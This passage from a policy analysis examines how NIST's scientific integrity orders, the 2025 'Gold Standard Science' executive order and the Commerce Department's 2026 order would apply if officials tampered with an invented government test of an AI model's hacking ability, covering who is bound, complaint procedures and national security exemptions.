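The second change was to NIST's own text. On January 30, Andrews removed wording from the section on protecting scientists and from an appendix to comply with an executive order, identified in the revision log as "Defending Women". The bans on interference, suppression and unreasonable delay stayed in. The edit was minor, but it came within ten days of the new president's inauguration, which shows how quickly a White House order could alter an integrity policy. NIST has since gone back to its 2019 policy.

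### The seven changes under the 2024 order

The table applies NIST's 2024 order to the invented hacking test. It assumes that the official making the change was someone the order covered.

| Change | Under the 2024 order | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alter the count | Forbidden | It falsifies data, which is research misconduct |
| Drop tasks | Forbidden, unless the tasks were faulty | Leaving out results can also be falsification |
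| Move the threshold | Permitted as an open policy decision; otherwise unclear | The order has no rule on thresholds |
| Misstate the uncertainty | Forbidden | Reports must represent findings accurately |
| Rewrite the summary | Forbidden if misleading; unclear for a word such as "limited" | The ban depends on what compromises accuracy |
| Withhold or delay the report | Suppression forbidden; a four-month wait unclear | The order does not define "unreasonable delay" |
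| Stop the test | Mostly permitted | Leaders may set research priorities |

The order was most effective at protecting data. An official who dropped tasks after seeing the score would have to show that the tasks were flawed. NIST counts omitting results as falsification when it leaves the research inaccurately represented, even if the remaining results are all genuine. However, honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct, and an official might claim either.

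Moving the threshold is the hardest of the seven to classify. Suppose an appointee announces that the government will tolerate more risk and will now issue warnings at 40%. This doesn't contradict any accepted scientific method, so it isn't inappropriate influence as NIST defined it. The Environmental Protection Agency's integrity policy, issued in the same month as DAO 216-23, more explicitly leaves such decisions alone. It "does not bind decision-makers to particular policy outcomes" (quoted in Borkowski, 2025, *EPA Issues Its Revised Scientific Integrity Policy*).

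If the official instead has the report present 40% as the staff's original threshold, that misrepresents their work and violates the order. It is less clear whether calling the increase a technical correction would also be a violation. The staff wrote down 30% before the test, and the order protected the design and evaluation of research from interference. A complainant could argue that changing a criterion after seeing the result goes against accepted methods. The official could reply that 30% was a policy choice from the start, and an investigator would find nothing in the order to settle the disagreement.

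How the rules would apply to the rewritten summary depends largely on who wrote it. If an official asked the scientists to call the model's ability "limited", and the word was misleading, the ban on altering the presentation of findings would apply. If the press office wrote its own summary, the scientists could review the scientific content, but the order didn't give them a veto.

An official who wanted to stay within the rules would be safest not running the test at all. The task force had listed "unduly halting research" among the ways managers can undermine scientific integrity, and the HHS policy prohibits inappropriate restrictions on resources that reduce the availability of science outside normal budgeting and priority-setting. NIST's order has no equivalent clause. An official who canceled the test halfway through, after seeing that the results would probably lead to a warning, might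 be suppressing a finding, but never scheduling it would be setting priorities unless a complainant had evidence of another purpose.

All of these rules applied equally to an official who exaggerated a risk.

### Officials above NIST

The order lists "political appointees" among the people it covers without limiting the term to those at NIST, so it could be read to cover an appointee in the Secretary's office who edited a NIST report. But the order was an internal directive of one bureau, and its clause on setting priorities refers to "NIST political appointees". It made the NIST director responsible for compliance by supervisors and managers, and a director has no power to discipline the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or anyone at the White House.

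The order could still indirectly restrain officials above NIST. If the Deputy Secretary telephoned the NIST director and asked for a misleading summary, whoever made the change at NIST would violate the order, regardless of who requested it. The director could therefore cite a written rule when refusing, which might be enough to stop an official who didn't want a quarrel on the record.

A more determined Secretary could take over the report and have the department's own press office write the first page, so nobody at NIST would have altered anything. The order's rule on outside referral went only as high as the NIST director's office, and the order had no procedure for complaints against officials above that level.

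## The 2025 Gold Standard Science order

President Trump revoked Biden's 2021 memorandum soon after taking office in January 2025, but the agency policies based on it stayed in force. On May 23, he signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which required agencies to undo those policies, set a new standard for federal science, and put political appointees in charge of complaints.

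### What the order asks of science

The order defines Gold Standard Science by nine properties. Researchers should make their work reproducible, use open methods, and report errors and uncertainty. They should draw on several disciplines, question their findings and assumptions, and test hypotheses that evidence could prove false. They should submit their work to unbiased peer review, treat negative results as valuable, and have no conflicts of interest. The order's definition of scientific information includes data, models and technical analysis in engineering and statistics, so it would cover a test of an AI model's hacking ability.

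Section 4 adds rules that bind agency heads as well as employees. Nobody may falsify results, and officials' public statements must be consistent with the analysis behind them. When officials use science in a decision, they must document the uncertainties and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

In the invented hacking test, an official would plainly break these rules by recording 59 solved tasks instead of 64, or by writing a summary that contradicted the tables. Section 4 names agency heads, so it would also apply to a Secretary of Commerce, whom NIST's 2024 order didn't clearly cover.

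FABBS's *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'*, a statement from a federation of behavioral science societies, notes that the order does not ban political interference. An official who shelved a report for political reasons would at most violate the requirement to publish influential findings "in a timely manner". Section 6(c) also exempts the "non-scientific aspects" of decisions, so an appointee may openly raise the threshold from 30% to 40%, but the order provides no way to decide which aspects are scientific.

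### The return to January 2021

Section 5 requires each agency to follow the integrity policy it had on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, until it finishes a new one. The order prevails where it conflicts with that earlier policy. Agencies also had to reverse any organizational changes and designations they had made because of the 2021 memorandum.

A year later, *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared agencies' current policies with archived versions. Several agencies had removed all mention of a Scientific Integrity Officer, and the National Science Foundation's policy no longer named anyone in that role. The policies of the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health had disappeared from their usual web addresses, though that alone doesn't prove the agencies had abolished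 them. Some agencies had written their first policy under Biden, so they had no earlier one to return to. The order set no deadline for the new policies, and the Commerce Department took until August 2026 to issue its own.

Section 5(c) also directed agencies to review their actions from January 20, 2021, to January 20, 2025, including their scientific evaluations, and bring them into line with the order. That period is exactly Biden's term and includes the AI Safety Institute's first work. The administration blames its predecessor for much of the misuse of science it describes, but a review meant to find bad science wherever it occurred would have covered other presidents' terms too.

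### Complaints under a senior appointee

Section 7 caused most of the controversy. It requires each agency head to designate a senior appointee (a presidential appointee, someone acting as one, or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service) to run the process for handling alleged violations. The process must provide for correcting scientific information in line with the Information Quality Act, which covers the quality of information agencies publish. The appointee may refer an employee to personnel officials for discipline if the conduct also broke the agency's own policies. They may consult people with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but the order doesn't require a scientist to take part in judging a case.

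Section 7(b) makes this process the "sole and exclusive means" of handling such complaints unless a law requires otherwise. It also covers complaints under an agency's other policies on the use and communication of science. If a scientist at the testing center saw an official change 64 to 59, the complaint would go through a process run by someone the Secretary of Commerce had picked. That might work well if the official was a laboratory manager. If the official was the Deputy Secretary, the appointee might have to rule against a superior, and if the official was the Secretary, against the person who had picked the appointee.

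Officials could also use the process to change a finding. An official who disliked the 32% could allege that the center had understated its uncertainty, which the order forbids, and ask the appointee for a correction. NIST's 2024 order required a scientific justification for such a change. Under the 2025 order, the official would still have to allege a violation, but a political appointee would decide whether one had occurred.

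### The guidance of June 2025

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, issued guidance on the nine properties on June 23, 2025. Much of it would be good practice at an AI testing center (White House OSTP, 2025). The guidance recommends that agencies promote registering study plans in advance, with measurable criteria for rejecting a hypothesis. If the center had publicly registered its 200 tasks and its 30% threshold before the hacking test, anyone could see a later change to either. The guidance also recommends that research reports include measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, and that agencies support "adversarial collaborations", in which teams with differing hypotheses design studies to test them rigorously.

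Under the guidance, agencies should also discourage "speculative claims" and extrapolations well beyond the data, especially where science is used in operations or regulation. The score of 64 out of 200 is data, but estimating the likelihood of a real attack requires extrapolating from it, and a risk assessment without such an estimate is not much use. A careful report that gave a range and stated its assumptions would probably meet the guidance, but an official who wanted to remove the estimate could still cite this passage.

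Agencies had to publish implementation plans by August 22, 2025, and report every year starting in September 2026. The guidance encouraged agencies to use AI tools to check protocols and detect bias in peer review. It did not specify who should judge complaints.

### The administration's case

*Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026), a report to the President, describes science's reproducibility problem at length. When researchers tried to reproduce 100 psychology studies, fewer than 40 attempts succeeded. More than a third of celebrated studies in experimental economics also failed to replicate, and irreproducible findings in preclinical medicine misdirect an estimated $28 billion a year. By 2012, other scientists had shown that a famous 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease was irreproducible, but it still gathered more than 800 citations and was not retracted until 15 years after publication.

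Kratsios blames incentives, because journals and funders reward new claims while researchers gain little from checking old ones. He expects AI to make this worse by producing plausible results faster than anyone can verify them. He thinks AI could also do much of the checking if scientists share their data and document their methods as the order requires.

These figures describe research in universities and companies. They are a good argument for funding replication and publishing data, but weaker evidence that federal risk assessments are unreliable. They also aren't a reason to have appointees judge complaints.

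The order's examples concern federal agencies. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted edits from a teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers, to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. Many schools stayed partly closed, although, according to the administration, the best evidence showed that children were unlikely to transmit the virus or become seriously ill. It is fair to object to an interested party editing scientific guidance, and an AI company could do the same with a report on its own model. But the order does little to prevent that beyond its general language on conflicts of interest.

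The right-whale case is stronger because a court agreed with the criticism. The National Marine Fisheries Service based an official opinion on a "worst-case" projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong. According to the order, the agency's proposed actions could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the opinion because seeking out the worst case had skewed how the agency treated the evidence. The Red Book described a similar problem, in which an agency builds a preference for caution into its scientific assumptions. An AI testing center could make the same mistake when assessing a model it feared.

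The order's remedies are more disclosure and more room for dissent. Agencies must publish the data, models and analyses behind influential findings. New integrity policies should provide for dissenting views and protect employees from attempts to deter "consideration of alternative scientific opinions". A tester who thought the 30% threshold was alarmist or too lax could rely on that protection. In Kratsios's view, science officials during the pandemic preferred consensus to informed dissent and failed to admit the limits of their knowledge.

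Kratsios also makes a democratic argument, writing that science can inform policymakers but can't determine the best policy or the tradeoffs they should make. *Sound policy demands sound science*, his June 2025 editorial in *Science*, presented the order as a response to scientists' own calls for self-correction. Taylor (2025), in *Ruse or Reform?*, reported that the editorial defended appointees' responsibility to help direct publicly funded research but did not directly answer criticism of the enforcement process. Voters can reasonably expect appointees to set research priorities and decide how much risk to accept, but that doesn't mean an appointee should decide whether a test score is accurate. In his 2026 report, Kratsios himself says that federally funded scientists have an independent role in designing and carrying out research.

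The order has supporters outside government. In *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*, the National Association of Scholars, which had campaigned for such rules since 2018, credited a generation of reformers with inspiring the order. The association argued that officials had used unreliable research to justify regulations without being accountable to elected policymakers, and it wanted Congress to make the reforms permanent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also welcomed the order.

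### Is the standard itself a good one?

Some of the order's factual claims were too strong. FABBS pointed to survey evidence that public confidence in scientists, though still lower than before the pandemic, rose between October 2023 and October 2024. In *You cannot 'restore' high scientific standards if they are already in place*, published in The Hill, University of Illinois computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson noted that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but that one publisher accounted for 80% of them and the overall rate was below one in 400. He did not object to the order's nine properties. He thought most scientists already aimed for them, and that the administration's own reports should meet them too.

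Six days after the signing, the *COS Statement on "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* (2025) rejected the order as counterproductive, although the Center for Open Science (COS) itself promotes reproducible research. The statement argued that few if any single studies have all nine properties and that the order sets no standard for non-scientific information. An official could therefore reject a sound but imperfect study and rely on ideology instead.

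A group of research leaders, including Brian Nosek, the executive director of the Center for Open Science, responded more favorably to OSTP's guidance. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) welcomed its emphasis on constructive skepticism and open communication. They advised agencies to apply the nine properties mainly to findings that many studies support, and less to each study alone. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, came from studies that might not have met the standard individually.

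They also wanted criticism of a finding to meet the same standards as the finding itself. This would be a useful rule for AI assessments. An appointee who called the hacking result too uncertain would have to publish an analysis with data and error margins, just as the center's staff had to. The order's rules on using and communicating science could support such a requirement, but the order does not state it explicitly.

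Taylor reports that Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the journal *Science*, thought it logical to fear that the administration would misuse the order, but also faulted scientists for being slow and defensive when others found errors in their work. The White House's *It is Possible to Support Science and Hold It Accountable* (2025) quoted his criticism of scientists but left out his view that the fear of misuse was logical.

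### Who should apply it?

Michaels and Wagner (2025), in *Fool's gold*, also published in *Science*, objected that the order "officially empowers political appointees to override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". David Michaels is an epidemiologist. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, had accused agencies of a "science charade" thirty years earlier, so it would be hard to dismiss her as a defender of the old system. They also warned that the review of Biden-era work could let appointees use a vague standard to rewrite regulations, according to a summary in Environmental Health News, *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*.

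Representative Paul Tonko and other members of Congress made similar objections in a letter to the President, published by Rep. Tonko's office (2025), and asked him to withdraw the order. They wrote that it authorized senior political staff to impose discipline and "unilaterally" correct scientific work. That goes further than the order's text, which lets the appointee refer employees to personnel officials for discipline but not punish them, and requires corrections to follow the Information Quality Act. These limits may not reassure a scientist much, because the personnel officials work for the agency head who chose the appointee.

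The Union of Concerned Scientists found that OSTP's guidance offers no protection against censorship or retaliation and does not clearly state who would hold officials accountable for interference. The guidance uses the word "independent" several times to describe outside researchers, peer reviewers and oversight, so the group was wrong to complain that the word never appears. But the group is right that the guidance never calls for government scientists to be independent of their political superiors.

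In an early use of the order, NOAA discontinued climate.gov in June 2025 and sent visitors to another site, with a banner that cited compliance with Executive Order 14303. The administration didn't explain which part of the standard the old site had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*. It may have had a sound reason, but an agency that cites a scientific standard to remove information should explain how the information failed to meet it.

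Giving integrity cases to a senior official has some merit. The 2022 task force found that career integrity officers were poorly placed to deal with their agencies' leaders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Envisioning Federal Scientific Integrity as a Tool to Protect Democracy*, three staff members of the Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledge that an official closer to the political level would have more authority, but add that this depends on the official acting in good faith. The 2025 order provides the authority but no independent check if the official does not act in good faith.

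### Disclosure and a changed number

Section 4(b) could do more than any other part of the order to protect an honest AI assessment. It requires agencies to publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind "influential scientific information", meaning information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. They must also release the models they used, including source code where applicable. Employees can't withhold such a model under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations unless the agency head approves in writing after notifying OSTP.

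For the hacking test, the center might publish the result of each task along with the computer logs. Anyone could then count 64 solved tasks and see that a report of 59 was wrong. A summary table would not be enough, since an official could change the table too. If the center dropped 20 tasks and released only the remaining 180, the published results would correctly add up to 27.8%, so outsiders would need the original list of 200 to detect the omission.

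Full publication could help attackers, though, or let developers train future models on the tasks. Section 4(b) makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and it applies only "to the extent practicable". The center could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs on the day of the test, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the logs. Inspectors with clearances could later check the logs against it.

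Critics of the disclosure rule worry that officials will use it to throw out evidence. During Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that limited its use of studies whose data were not public, including studies based on private medical records. A court later vacated that rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) asked OSTP to state that agencies should not disregard a study just because its data are not public, but the June guidance contains no such statement.

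The 2025 order doesn't ban studies that use private data, but it lists data transparency among the factors officials should consider when weighing evidence. An official might therefore give an AI test result less weight because the center kept the logs secret, even if it had good security reasons.

### The national security exemption

Much of the center's work may fall outside the order. Under section 8(b), the order covers work on foreign affairs, the military, national security or homeland security only as far as the agency head decides, in their "sole and exclusive discretion", that it should. Since the center tests models for dangers to national security and evaluates Chinese models, it would be easy to argue that nearly all of its work falls into these categories.

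The exemption is also the default, so the order wouldn't apply to that work unless the Secretary of Commerce decided that it should. The Secretary could apply the order selectively, for example by requiring disclosure for a test of a Chinese model but not of an American one.

The exemption is broader than protecting secrets requires, because the disclosure rule already has an exception for national security. Section 8(b) also lifts the order's other rules for exempt work, including the ban on falsifying results and the requirement that public statements match the analysis. NIST's separate rules on research misconduct would still forbid falsification. Exempt work would fall outside the order's exclusive complaint process, so a scientist might do better under the agency's own policy, if that policy was good.

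The National Association of Scholars supported the exemption as a temporary measure, so that the public could first see how the reforms worked in civilian research. But it warned that officials might use the exemption to hide politicized climate research in the Defense Department. Officials of either party could also use it to hide politicized AI research.

### Leaving out unlikely disasters

Section 4(e) requires employees to be transparent about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. It adds that agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones in their decisions only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The administration's main example of such a scenario is RCP 8.5, a climate scenario that assumes very heavy use of coal.

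The order has some academic support on this point. Pielke (2025) argued in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* that RCP 8.5 was already impossible because actual emissions had fallen so far below it, yet researchers kept using it in thousands of papers. He still thought worst cases were important for testing whether a policy would survive an improbable but plausible event. Choosing them involves value judgments, so he didn't want a directive from any administration, including Trump's, or a small panel of experts to define them.

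For AI, leaving out an unlikely scenario could change an assessment's conclusion completely. Consider a government that faces two possible attacks, with invented figures:

| Scenario | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic attack | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Lesser attack | 20% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |

The total expected loss is $5.2 billion. If an official excludes the catastrophic attack as highly unlikely, the expected loss falls by about 96%, to $0.2 billion. A $1 billion precaution that prevents both attacks is well worth taking against the full $5.2 billion, but excluding the catastrophic attack makes it look like a waste of money, even though the official hasn't altered any test score.

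The precaution would pay for itself even if the true chance of the catastrophic attack were only 0.016%, about one in 6,000, so the difficulty of measuring a probability as small as 0.1% matters less than it might seem. But the evidence might allow anything from 0.001% to 1%, in which case the expected loss from the attack would be anywhere between $50 million and $50 billion.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed that agencies should not ignore a catastrophic risk only because its probability falls below an arbitrary cutoff. He also cautioned against relying on the calculation alone when it multiplies an enormous loss by a tiny, uncertain probability. He wanted agencies to explain their reasoning alongside the calculation.

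Trying to eliminate every worst case can also be a mistake. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that it may impose high costs, create new risks or give up large benefits. For example, holding back a powerful AI model might delay a medical treatment as well as an attack. This is a reason to count the benefits, but it doesn't justify treating a $5 trillion loss as impossible.

Defenders of the order could best reply that its exception for pertinent scenarios already covers such cases. A center that tests models for dangers to national security could hardly call a catastrophic attack irrelevant. The clause also concerns what agencies rely on in decisions, so staff could keep the scenario in their report, clearly labeled as a 0.1% chance. It might not even restrict a scenario that is highly unlikely but not "overly precautionary", since the text joins the two descriptions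 with "and".

That reading is reasonable, and an honest official could easily follow it. But the order does not define "highly unlikely", "overly precautionary" or "pertinent". If scientists complained that an official had wrongly left out the catastrophic attack, a senior appointee would direct the process for settling the complaint.

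## The rules now in force at the Commerce Department and NIST

A scientist at the testing center who sees an official soften a report can now appeal to two documents. NIST's 2019 integrity order forbids suppressing research but applies only to people at NIST. The Commerce Department's August 2026 order applies to nearly everyone in the department, including political appointees, but does not ban political interference.

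### The order that Commerce put on hold

The Department of Commerce (2025) reported on August 22, 2025, that it had paused DAO 216-23, its department-wide order of January 15, 2025. It had also put the Deputy Secretary in charge of Gold Standard Science and expected to have a new order by the end of the year. The new order took effect on August 19, 2026, almost eight months late.

The plan did not mention the paused order's ban on political interference. A reporter found the omission by comparing the old and new texts for NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The January 2025 version barred attempts to shape or interfere in scientific work "against well-accepted scientific methods and theories or without scientific justification". It also required the department to ensure that nobody suppressed, delayed or altered findings for political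 purposes.

NIST's 2024 order had used nearly the same definition without the word "or", a difference that could matter if an official raised a threshold after seeing the score and called the change a technical correction. That might fall outside NIST's definition, because the new number would not violate any accepted method. Under the department's wording, the lack of a scientific justification would have been enough for a violation.

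During the pause, the order stayed in the Department of Commerce's *Department Administrative Orders*, the department's online list of standing orders, and it was still there in December 2025. An employee who looked it up would have found a ban on interference that the department had stopped applying.

It is unclear which department-wide policy applied in the meantime. Executive Order 14303 directed agencies to return to their policies of January 19, 2021. NOAA reinstated its old order on June 4, 2025, and the Interior Department returned to a 2014 text, according to USGS's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*. For the Commerce Department as a whole, the equivalent would be its 2011 memorandum. That memorandum bars press officers from ever asking or directing an employee to alter scientific findings, according to *Agency Publishing Policies* (2018) from PEER,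 a group that supports environmental whistleblowers. The August 2026 order neither repeals nor mentions the memorandum, so the rule might still apply, but an employee would be unwise to rely on it.

### What NIST's 2019 order forbids

NIST issued its current order on March 20, 2019, but the text is older. The order's revision history begins with a draft of August 2012 and ends with an update in April 2017. NIST wrote the text with measurement science and journal articles in mind, and had no reason to consider warnings about AI models.

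Even so, its main prohibition is broad. NIST managers and individual scientists violate scientific integrity if they engage in "distortion, alteration, concealment, censorship, or suppression" of valid research. Managers may let economic motives influence research priorities, but they may not suppress findings for fear of hurting a company. Another clause states that there "should be no non-scientific interference" in reporting scientific work, except where the law prohibits publication or where interference is needed to protect privacy, proprietary information or national security. That clause doesn't depend on accepted methods or political motive. But "should" is weaker than the 2024 order's "shall", so an investigator might treat the clause as a principle rather than a rule.

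The 2019 order also allows some limits on releasing research, which can come from contracts, the terms of civil service employment, or the technical programs that Congress, the Commerce Department and NIST's managers choose to pursue. An official might try to justify withholding a report as a decision about the center's program, but could not justify changing the report that way, because the exception covers only limits on release.

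The order applies to NIST employees and associates "engaged in scientific activities at or for NIST". Unlike the 2024 order, it doesn't name political appointees. The ban on suppression should still cover NIST's director, Arvind Raman, because the director is part of NIST management. It would not cover the Deputy Secretary or a press officer on the Secretary's staff.

Enforcement is the weakest part of these rules. NIST promises that people who raise concerns will not suffer retribution, but its order names no integrity officer and sets out no steps for a complaint. It also has no equivalent of the 2024 rule that sent complaints about the director's office outside NIST. The director sets the integrity policy, and the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs decides how to carry it out. While Raman was the center's acting head, the same appointee ran the center and set the policy meant to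 protect its findings.

NIST doesn't appear to have replaced the order since. In its part of the August 2025 plan, NIST said it was updating its integrity directives to include the nine properties of Gold Standard Science, and it promised new training and town hall meetings. Its program page, last updated two weeks before the plan, combined old and new wording. The page's definition of scientific integrity followed the government-wide one of 2023 but left out the sentence about protection from inappropriate influence. The page also included a statement, close to the 2019 text, that research should be free from political allegiances that are not essential to science. It still listed Anne Andrews as the Scientific Integrity Officer to whom staff should take their concerns.

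NIST also proposed measuring its progress by, for example, the share of its award solicitations that discuss the nine properties and the share of its papers with full public data. None of these measures would detect a suppressed finding. But NIST also planned to search its publication system for bottlenecks in clearance. If the center's reports go through that system, the records could show whether they wait longer for approval than other work.

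### Whom the 2026 order covers and what it bans

The revised DAO 216-23, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), covers more people than any NIST order could. It applies to everyone at the department who does science, manages it, or handles scientific information, explicitly including political appointees. "Scientific information" includes any communication of facts or data in any form, so a Deputy Secretary who rewrote the first page of a test report would be handling it. On a plain reading, the order also covers the Secretary. It doesn't cover White House officials, which could matter if some of the center's officials answer to the White House.

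Unlike the executive order, DAO 216-23 has no exemption for national security work, so its ban on falsification applies to all of the department's science, including the center's tests.

The order prohibits research misconduct and "violations of Scientific Integrity". It defines misconduct as NIST does, so falsification includes changing or omitting results. The order is much vaguer about integrity violations. A clause on investigations refers to violations "as defined in Section 6", but Section 6 prohibits them without defining them. The order comes closest to defining them in its description of scientific integrity, which calls for professional practice, ethical behavior, honesty, objectivity and transparency in doing, managing, using and communicating science.

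A defender of the order could argue that those principles make a separate ban unnecessary. An official who buries a finding, whether to protect a company or for any other reason, is not being objective or transparent. A general duty of honesty may also cover misconduct that a detailed list would miss, and it avoids arguments about whether a motive was political.

But people accused of a violation will want to know which rule they broke, and "objectivity" is broad enough for them to dispute what it requires. They could also point out that the department removed the previous version's express ban on political suppression and delay, and investigators might reasonably conclude that the deletion was meant to change something. Scientists deciding whether to refuse an instruction are also better off if they can quote an explicit rule instead of having to interpret a principle.

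### How a complaint would proceed

The Secretary designates a senior employee as the department's Scientific Integrity Officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. If the Secretary doesn't designate anyone, the Deputy Secretary or someone the Deputy chooses serves as the officer. The order doesn't require the officer to be a scientist or a career employee.

A complaint must be in writing and should name each person accused, set out the facts, and list any supporting documents and witnesses. These requirements suit a case of faked data, where the culprit is usually a known researcher. They are harder to meet when a report comes back from the Secretary's office with its summary rewritten and no indication of who changed it.

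The officer has 14 days to decide whether the complaint warrants an investigation. If it doesn't, the officer closes the case and must give reasons to both sides. If it does, the officer picks a committee of five department employees:

- a senior employee with experience in research administration, ethics or management, who chairs it
- a government lawyer, normally from the department's Office of General Counsel
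- three experts with scientific credentials relevant to the complaint, at least one of whom should come from another part of the department

Giving scientists three of the five seats is a strength, since the executive order didn't require a scientist to take part in any decision. The three experts could uphold a complaint over the objections of the chair and the lawyer, but those two need only one expert to form a majority against it. The department's order doesn't allow for members from outside the department, which may have few people who understand AI testing but don't work at the center. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and analyzes the risks of advanced AI, is one place to look for them. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the order provides only that a member with a verified conflict "may" be recused.

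The committee has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report. The integrity officer then has seven days to make the final determination. The order does not bind the officer to the committee's findings or require a written explanation for rejecting them. Employees who face discipline can use the department's grievance process, but a complainant who loses cannot appeal.

If every step took as long as the department's order allows, the decision would come 171 days (14 + 120 + 30 + 7) after the complaint, plus the time the officer took to form the committee. NIST's 2024 order set no deadlines, so the department's deadlines are an improvement for most kinds of research. The process would still be too slow for a warning about a model that was about to become available for download, and neither order provides a way to undo a disputed edit or release a report while a complaint is pending.

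The integrity officer must refer a complaint to the department's inspector general if the accused works under the direct supervision of the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's office. NIST's director reports to the Secretary, so a complaint about the director would probably qualify, as would one about the Deputy Secretary. This is better than the 2024 order's reference to an unnamed "appropriate outside organization", but it doesn't cover the Secretary, who has no supervisor in the department.

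After a violation, the officer refers the offender to a supervisor for discipline, which can range from a written warning to dismissal. The department must correct information that contains fabrication, falsification, plagiarism or honest error, and notify the appropriate audiences. These duties do little for a report that was never published, because there is no public error to correct.

The order limits who may learn the names of complainants and witnesses during an investigation, but that limit ends "with respect to the findings" once the officer has decided the case. This might discourage a scientist from accusing an appointee. The order does not change employees' rights under whistleblower law.

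### NIST's procedure or the department's

Complaints from staff at the testing center may never reach the department's committee. Under the 2026 order, bureaus with established procedures investigate and judge complaints themselves, and the committee handles complaints from bureaus that have none. NIST appears to have such procedures, since it has an integrity officer and its 2024 order cited a separate procedure for resolving complaints, PR 5101.01. NIST has not clearly stated in public whether that procedure remained in force after the return to the 2019 text.

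For an ordinary dispute, a complaint inside NIST might be preferable, because the people judging it would know more about testing and the 2019 order gives them an explicit ban on suppression. A complaint about NIST's own leaders would be safer with the inspector general. However, the 2026 order's referral rule is in the section on the department's committee, so it is unclear whether such a complaint must go to the inspector general if the bureau has its own procedure.

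The department also keeps some control over NIST's rules. Its integrity officer must ensure that they do not conflict with the department's 2026 order, the executive order or OSTP's guidance. NIST's ban on suppression probably does not conflict, since the department describes its own order as a set of minimum requirements. But the integrity officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary, makes that judgment, and NIST is rewriting its text anyway.

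The table compares the two NIST orders with the department's.

| | NIST 2019 | NIST 2024 | Commerce 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | NIST employees and associates engaged in science | NIST staff, political appointees, interns and advisers | Anyone in the department who does, manages or handles science, including appointees |
| What is banned | Distorting or suppressing research, by NIST managers or scientists | Inappropriate influence, political interference, suppression, unreasonable delay | Research misconduct and undefined "violations of Scientific Integrity" |
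| Who decides | Not specified | Normally the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs | The bureau, if it has a procedure; otherwise the department's integrity officer, after a committee reports |
| What is published | Data behind published research | Findings used in policy, where practicable; a yearly count of investigations | Notices of corrections |

The last row may matter most to outsiders. Twice a year, bureaus must send the department's integrity officer a confidential report on all their complaints. If NIST stopped publishing its own annual report, the public could no longer tell whether anyone at the testing center had complained.

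### The companion order

The Department of Commerce issued a new order, DAO 216-27, on the same day it revised DAO 216-23, according to its log of changes. The order's title begins "Establishing Gold Standard Science in the Department of Commerce". The 2025 plan had promised that the order would apply the nine properties to every bureau, make training mandatory, and provide for oversight and annual audits.

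The section of DAO 216-23 on the integrity officer includes a sentence stating that the section mirrors the one in DAO 216-23 and will remain in effect if that order is revised or rescinded. This makes no sense in DAO 216-23 itself, and the sentence probably came from a draft of the companion order. If so, the two orders share an integrity officer, and a future Secretary would have to change both to remove the position.

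The companion order probably did not restore the ban on interference. It carries out an executive order that contains no such ban, and professional groups were still asking for the language to be restored two months after both department orders took effect.

### Why the ban disappeared

The department has not publicly explained the deletion, and its spokespeople did not respond to NPR. The new text took effect one day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by noncitizens. A team with ties to a think tank founded by former Trump officials produced the report. Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under Biden, thought it "entirely possible" that the department had changed the policy to fit what it had just done.

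The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove much. The department had announced a year earlier that it would replace the order, so the Census report can't have been the original reason. *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation also removed its own language on political interference. Similar deletions at two agencies look more like a common approach to the executive order than a change made to benefit one report. That explanation would be more worrying for NIST, because the deletion would then have little to do with the census.

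Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the Secretary on October 14 to ask what internal review had led to the change and requested an answer by November 9. His letter named NIST among the agencies at risk. On October 19, twenty organizations that use or produce federal statistics, including the American Statistical Association and the ratings company Nielsen, signed COPAFS's letter, *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026). They asked the department to restore both the ban and explicit protection for whistleblowers.

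Most of this criticism concerns population and economic data, but the deletion may leave AI testing more exposed. A separate federal regulation requires statistical agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, to keep their data free from undue influence. NIST is not a statistical agency, so that regulation doesn't protect its testers.

### The seven changes under the 2026 order

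Altering the count or dropping valid tasks is falsification under the 2026 order, as it was under NIST's 2024 order. The 2026 order is stronger on this point because it clearly applies to an appointee in the Secretary's office.

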